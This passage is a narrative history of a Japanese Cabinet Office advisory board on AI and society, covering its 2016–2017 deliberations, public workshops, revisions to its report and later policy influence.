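One ethical question was whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash should protect its driver or a pedestrian, and who should decide. Michiteru Kitazaki, the secretariat's policy fellow, conceded that the dilemma had no solution but thought the board could still ask which way of deciding society would accept. The table grouped this question with credit scoring and with chatbots that play on people's feelings, under a common worry about AI ranking or manipulating people without their knowledge. The grouping is strained, because credit scoring and crash decisions have little in common except that a machine sets the priorities.

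The July call illustrated the legal questions with a car that mistakes a new brand of snack packet for a child, brakes hard and causes a rear-end collision. The fault might lie with the car, the driving system or the map data. Traffic law defined a vehicle but not a driver. Cameras that make the car safer also record passers-by, which raises a privacy question.

**Economy.** Drivers could lose their jobs, and somebody would have to pay for their move to other work. Matsuo also raised the danger of depending on one supplier. Many carmakers bought their image recognition from a single company, Mobileye, and he doubted the Japanese government could do much if that technology proved faulty.

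The questions about society were whether anyone may force old people to use automated driving if it is safer for them, and whether ride-sharing will reach people who have no smartphone or who live where there are too few customers.

In July, officials had left the education heading blank for mobility. By September, they had added that people must learn how to share control with the car and not to trust it too much.

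**Research and development.** Engineers need to design a safe handover between the car and the driver, and to protect a growing number of connected devices from attack.

The legal questions led to the most substantial argument of the day. In July Shimpo had feared needless regulation, but now he stressed that the absence of rules could also frighten companies. No law specifically prohibited automated driving, he said, yet Japanese firms hesitated while foreign ones were already running cars in Japan. This noticeable shift of emphasis did not quite contradict his earlier position, because a rule that settles who is liable can encourage a manufacturer. He also warned that the issues changed completely between Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, and Level 4, which was full automation on the scale used at the time.

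Arai doubted that clearer rules would be enough, because current AI learned from statistics and its makers knew in advance that it might behave unpredictably in a situation missing from its data. If self-driving cars prevented 1,000 deaths but one of them killed a child in circumstances where any human would have seen the danger, a court would consider the child's death and not the deaths prevented. New medicines also carry a statistical risk, but patients can be told about it and agree to take them, whereas pedestrians have not agreed to the risk from self-driving cars.

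Shimpo replied that civil liability was a familiar matter of risk and insurance and should be kept separate from the threat of criminal charges. Hayashi largely agreed, saying that insurers had dealt with unforeseeable losses since the early days of Lloyd's and merchant shipping, and that manufacturers were held back because nobody had settled how to divide responsibility, even at Level 3. Insurance determines who pays, but it does not resolve Arai's question of whether the public would tolerate the one death for the sake of the others. The board left that question open.

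Shimpo also objected to the table more generally, arguing that a list of risks can make people overlook whatever is not on it, and that common issues can be no clearer than the individual ones they come from. Harayama agreed that the cases still needed work and proposed a smaller session of about half a day to go through them.

A guest talk that afternoon showed that it was hard to state common issues about "AI" because people who agreed it should go ahead often had different machines in mind. Reiko Kanda of the Nippon Institute for Research Advancement (NIRA), a think tank, presented a study by Kumon and Haneki (2016), *AIをどう見るか* ("How Should We See AI?"). It classified about 200 short essays on thinking machines that the American literary agent John Brockman had collected, mostly from scientists and other intellectuals, by what kind of AI each writer imagined, whether the writer thought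 it was achievable and would have good effects, and whether the writer wanted to press ahead. When each question was counted separately, the most common answers described human-level AI that was achievable, beneficial and worth promoting. The most common combination of answers from individual writers was just as optimistic, but about AI that stayed well below human level.

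## October 2016 to March 2017: from common issues to the published report

### 13 October: the workshop

The smaller session that Harayama had proposed in September took place on 13 October. Five members of the board (Harayama, Ema, Suzuki, Hashimoto and Wakatabe) spent three hours with eight students and two outside experts: Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks and a science communicator from the Miraikan, a national science museum in Tokyo. They split into groups of about six and brainstormed on ethics, law, the economy, society and education in turn. Then they read the other groups' ideas and voted for the ones they agreed with.

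The aim of the workshop was to find issues that the board had overlooked. Some ideas in the Cabinet Office's record were blunter than anything in the issue table. Someone asked whether privacy was really so important, and someone else wanted a special zone without AI. Another suggestion was to define adulthood by the ability to use AI. Someone also complained that the whole discussion came too late, because people's ethical views change faster than anyone can debate them.

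Five days later, Hideo Fuseda of the secretariat told the board that some of the ideas were new but many had come up before. Some repetition was likely because a third of the people in the room were board members, though the board may also have already covered the subject well.

### 18 October: what was new about AI

At the fifth meeting, Michiteru Kitazaki, the secretariat's policy fellow, presented the common issues as a short text that would become the main chapter of the report. Members liked it but thought the opening lacked something. Noriyuki Yanagawa, the economist, asked what AI would change that earlier technologies had not. Kazuo Hashimoto, who had pointed out that system designers had always considered social effects, answered in part that AI reached further into the human side of a service, so designers had more interactions to think about.

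The January draft listed three differences. AI technology could replace work that people had thought required intelligence, it advanced very quickly, and it worked inside services, where users could not see it.

The point about visibility probably came mainly from Noriko Arai. In October she argued that companies mostly sell AI to other companies, so consumers meet it only inside a finished product or service. A patient who receives a diagnosis, for example, cannot tell whether AI contributed to it. Teaching consumers about AI would therefore do little good unless companies disclosed where they used it.

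Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher, thought that Japan also needed commercial strength for its discussions to have any effect. He said that Japan had lost the search engine market and so could no longer debate how search engines ought to work. Arai disagreed, saying that Europeans had not won that market either, but had understood the technology and its weak points well enough to demand a right to be forgotten. Arai's example shows that a country can influence a technology without leading the industry, although a market as large as Europe's makes this easier.

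Yanagawa then asked whether the report treated progress in AI as a given that society must adapt to or as something society could shape. Matsuo wanted the report to take the second view. Harayama conceded that the board had started by assuming that AI research would advance. She thought the section on research and development could address the people who decided how it advanced.

Arisa Ema said the report should not jump straight to the final state, because a new technology often causes confusion before things settle down. Harayama added that the next technology now tends to arrive before society has adjusted to the last one. The secretariat put a warning about temporary inefficiency into the January draft.

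Masazumi Wakatabe suggested moving the chapter on the board's method to an appendix. Matsuo objected that anyone can comment on AI and ethics, and that the board's work was valuable because it derived common issues from concrete cases. Arai agreed, saying that without the cases nobody would quote the report. Yanagawa also wanted to keep the chapter but warned that journalists would probably skip it. He disliked its working title, "How the examination proceeded", and officials changed it to "The Board's Approach".

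### Harayama's talks to foreign audiences

Harayama had already begun presenting the board's work to foreign audiences, mostly in Japan. She spoke to science ministers in Kyoto on 2 October and at a symposium that the French embassy co-hosted on 12 October. A week later she, Matsuo and Toru Nishikawa addressed young leaders from the World Economic Forum.

Harayama was especially interested in the OECD, which was planning an organisation-wide programme on digitalization for 2017 and 2018. She told members that national governments cite OECD reports, so she wanted those reports to include the board's concerns. She planned to speak by video from Tokyo at the OECD's AI forum on 17 November. MIC was funding and co-hosting the forum and sending a speaker to present its own work.

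For the British-Japanese meeting in London on 29 November, Harayama turned the common issues into questions, such as how far people should allow AI to stir up their emotions. She also mentioned the loss of anonymity in public places and "off switches". In early January, the secretariat sent an English version of the common issues and the issue table to embassies in Tokyo.

### The workshops at the Miraikan

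The museum's workshops were meant for ordinary visitors. In about fifteen minutes, a science communicator explained what AI was, described a researcher's picture of life in ten years' time and discussed how realistic it was. Visitors then added people and dialogue to the scene on a worksheet. The four subjects, one for each of the board's areas, were self-driving cars, novels written by AI, medical AI and conversation with AI.

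Officials had expected ten to twenty visitors at a time. The Cabinet Office counted 50 sessions, 226 participants and 391 opinions, an average of four or five people per session. It dated the first session to 16 November and the last to 26 February 2017, although its activity chart gives 26 November as the start.

By the board's last meeting, on 20 January, the museum had held 33 sessions and collected 270 opinions. Ozawa, who presented them, said that hopes and worries were about equally common and that the opinions largely matched the board's own. This agreement is weak support for the board's conclusions, because the museum had taken its topics from the board and interviewed board members to write the scenarios.

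The more useful comments were about small things that the board had not considered. One visitor thought it would be sad to come home and find a self-driving car waiting instead of a parent. Another worried that if AI wrote a different novel for each reader, people would have fewer books to talk about together. Someone who had a licence but rarely drove wanted a self-driving car only if it was completely safe.

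Arai was struck by how clever visitors assumed AI to be. She said her own exam software now scored in the top fifth of candidates but still had no real intelligence. She asked the museum to explain that AI could be useful without being what people imagined.

### What the report contains

The draft that members discussed in January had about 21,000 Japanese characters and an appendix of more than 120 pages. Kitazaki thought anyone could read the main text in one or two hours. The published report has the same six viewpoints.

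On ethics, the board wanted people to watch how the balance between human and machine judgement changes. It worried that AI might manipulate or rank people without their knowledge, and it expected AI to alter ideas about human ability and the value of creative work. On law, it wanted clear responsibility for accidents, insurance for unpredictable ones, and attention to the risk of not using AI as well as the risk of using it. To encourage the use of AI-generated works, it favoured contracts and guidelines over traditional exclusive rights.

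The board expected AI to change workers' tasks more than it would eliminate jobs. But if workers' skills did not match the new tasks, Japan could have unemployment and labour shortages at the same time. The board said that workers would need help moving between jobs, and that the state should consider whether macroeconomic measures and a safety net were necessary. For education, it wanted a curriculum based on evidence about what AI does badly, so that schools could concentrate on abilities such as understanding meaning deeply and working with others.

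On society, the board wanted people to be free to choose whether to use AI, and wanted dialogue between those who chose differently. It was concerned about unequal access, uneven social costs and new social pathologies, which University Journal Online summarised as dependence on AI, overconfidence in it and excessive rejection of it. On research and development, the board asked researchers to follow ethical codes and to make AI secure, controllable and transparent. It also wanted more joint work with the humanities and social sciences, and long-term research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

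### How members changed the January draft

At the last meeting, members left the final wording to Harayama. Several objections in the January minutes led to changes in the published headings.

Shinya Ouchi, the labour lawyer, complained about the order of the draft, which covered employment under the economy, turned to social issues, and then returned to employment under education. He feared it might be too late for such a major change, but officials moved education to fourth place and social issues to fifth. He also complained that "social" issues were a vague category that overlapped with the rest, but this was harder to fix without abandoning the six viewpoints.

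Fumio Shimpo, the information lawyer, objected that a heading about reconciling the convenience of AI with the protection of personal information did not mention privacy. He was mainly concerned about profiling, which he said was already starting to be used to predict crime and could violate people's rights. He suggested "the use of big data, including the protection of personal information and privacy", and officials adopted his Japanese wording exactly. The new heading is broader, but it leaves out the possible conflict between convenience and protection.

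Shimpo also proposed opening the legal section with the use of AI instead of responsibility for accidents, because he thought that starting with accidents implied that AI would cause them. The published heading still begins with accidents.

Ouchi also wanted the report to state forcefully that employment policy and education policy should work together. He said training alone would not move people into new jobs, because the labour market also had to match them with employers. Wakatabe agreed and wanted other economic policies included. The final heading on the role of the state names economic policy alongside "education and employment policies" that enable workers to move.

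Ema asked for more attention to values that people with different outlooks could still share. The first heading on social issues now includes dialogue about such values. Another heading in that section includes discrimination, which Kitazaki had not mentioned when he went through that part of the draft in January.

Members also disagreed about insurance. Izumi Hayashi, the intellectual property lawyer, wanted a footnote on accidents with no clear culprit to refer to the future, since the main text already recommended insurance for nearer-term risks. Arai replied that every company working on Level 4 automation was facing the problem now. She asked who would take out the insurance, given that a car's owner could not know what its software had learned. Kitazaki was thinking of both manufacturers' insurance and compulsory motor insurance. Ouchi pointed out that the draft did not distinguish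 private from social insurance, or civil from criminal liability, and that experts would find much to criticize. Harayama promised to rework the passage, and the published heading still recommends insurance.

Hashimoto thought the draft's idea of transparency was too narrow. Even a complete record of a computer's calculations might not count as an explanation to the people affected, and an autonomous system that learned from other systems could become impossible to trace. Arai thought companies could not reasonably be held responsible for everything their products might later connect to and wanted to leave that problem to separate research.

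The board never properly discussed military use. Ema had raised it at the beginning, and in October she said that avoiding the subject was the worst option because other countries were debating it. Harayama called the subject delicate. In January Ema suggested including military use under uses that designers had not intended, and Harayama said the report might acknowledge that the board had been unable to cover it. Neither military use nor deliberate misuse appears in any of the published headings.

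### Whether to recommend policies

Wakatabe had been pressing for recommendations since October. He said that social science papers normally end with policy implications, and that a list of tasks for the government would make the report stronger. Harayama doubted that the board could go that far, because the ministries were at different stages. She preferred to set out what each group, from officials to ordinary citizens, ought to think about and act on.

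Shimpo argued in January that such a broad discussion had been possible because the board was an informal *kondankai*, not a council or a strategy committee. He said the report should be presented as the start of a debate, because he feared critics would otherwise ask whether this was all the members had managed to consider.

Wakatabe tried once more, proposing that the conclusion at least list what members had agreed on, starting with employment. Harayama was willing only to say which considerations the ministries' policies should take into account.

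Shimpo's caution was reasonable for subjects such as liability, where the lawyers disagreed. It was less convincing for employment, because Ouchi and Wakatabe wanted much the same thing, nobody at the meeting opposed it, and an official from the health and labour ministry was present.

### Superintelligence and the Asilomar meeting

Wakatabe had also pointed out in October that films like *The Terminator* made people afraid of AI, however far-fetched the plots were. Harayama proposed dealing with such fears in a text box, separate from the main argument. Officials titled the box "Will AI Surpass Humans?", the title of Matsuo's book.

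According to Kitazaki, the box drew on the opinions of experts, who thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) was very unlikely to emerge from extending existing techniques such as machine learning. They ruled it out for several decades. Officials added that there was room for both realistic discussion of current technology and planning for the worst case, however improbable.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks AI completes half the time, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reported that public models had reached tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This falls short of superintelligence, but it makes the box's confident claim about "several decades" look misplaced after less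 than ten years, especially as the progress has come from machine learning.

Matsuo had just returned from a meeting where people took the long-term questions more seriously. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had held it at Asilomar in California. Those attending included AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, company leaders such as Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Matsuo told the board that, to his surprise, nearly everyone there agreed that deep learning was behind the current advances. When he said he worked as an evangelist for deep learning in Japan, people reacted as if they could not see why anyone needed to, which shocked him.

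Many researchers at Asilomar discussed value alignment, which means getting a machine to act on human values. Matsuo described how they hoped to have machines learn these values. Psychologists objected that people often don't do what they say is right, so a machine could not learn ethics by watching them. A military expert thought the idea naive, given how badly people's values already worked in practice.

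Drawing on this and on a recent talk with government cybersecurity officials, Matsuo said that people in cybersecurity assume somebody will act maliciously. The board had never decided whether to make that assumption, he said, and this had made its discussions unclear. Harayama accepted cybersecurity as a subject for later work. Officials added a reference to the Asilomar meeting to the report.

### What followed

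Yosuke Tsuruho, the minister, opened the last meeting by promising to reflect the report in the government's 2017 science and technology strategy, due that spring, so that ministries would work out the details.

Some related work was already under way. In November the Japan Science and Technology Agency had chosen 11 of 67 proposals for its programme on people and information technology, including one led by Ema and one led by Shimpo. An education ministry official told the board that this funding was a way to act on the board's policy proposals, although Harayama had just declined to make specific ones. Shoko Suzuki joined a group at the research institute RIKEN that studied AI in society, and Hayashi and Yanagawa sat on a government committee about rights in data and AI-generated works.

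In 2018 the government convened a council, whose members included Ema, to write principles for human-centric AI. This task was more prescriptive than the board's. The resulting *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, in the Cabinet Office's English text, again presents Society 5.0 as the goal and cites the Stanford University study of AI in 2030 that the board had used.

Several members later held public roles. Wakatabe became a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan in 2018. In 2025 Matsuo chaired the government's expert panel on AI strategy, and Harayama and Ema were members.

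### The charge of ethics-washing

In 2023 a scholarly critic accused Japan of "ethics-washing on a national scale", meaning that talk of ethics made its AI policy look responsible while leaving the underlying problems alone. The critic argued that this perpetuated inequality and discrimination, which AI was likely to entrench further. The charge concerns Japanese AI ethics from 2014 to 2023 as a whole, including the board, the later principles and the wider programme for Society 5.0.

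The board's own stated aims give the charge some support. Kitazaki told the last meeting that the conclusion would repeat Harayama's point about steering instead of braking, and would call for getting the greatest benefit from AI in building Society 5.0. He went through the draft without mentioning any use of AI that the government should forbid.

But the board also aimed to examine people's worries without rushing to reassure them, and some members thought the public was not worried enough. Ouchi, who described himself as strongly in favour of AI, said companies were too optimistic about its effects on work. He wanted the government to plan for a rather pessimistic scenario, because doing nothing could end very badly for companies and workers.
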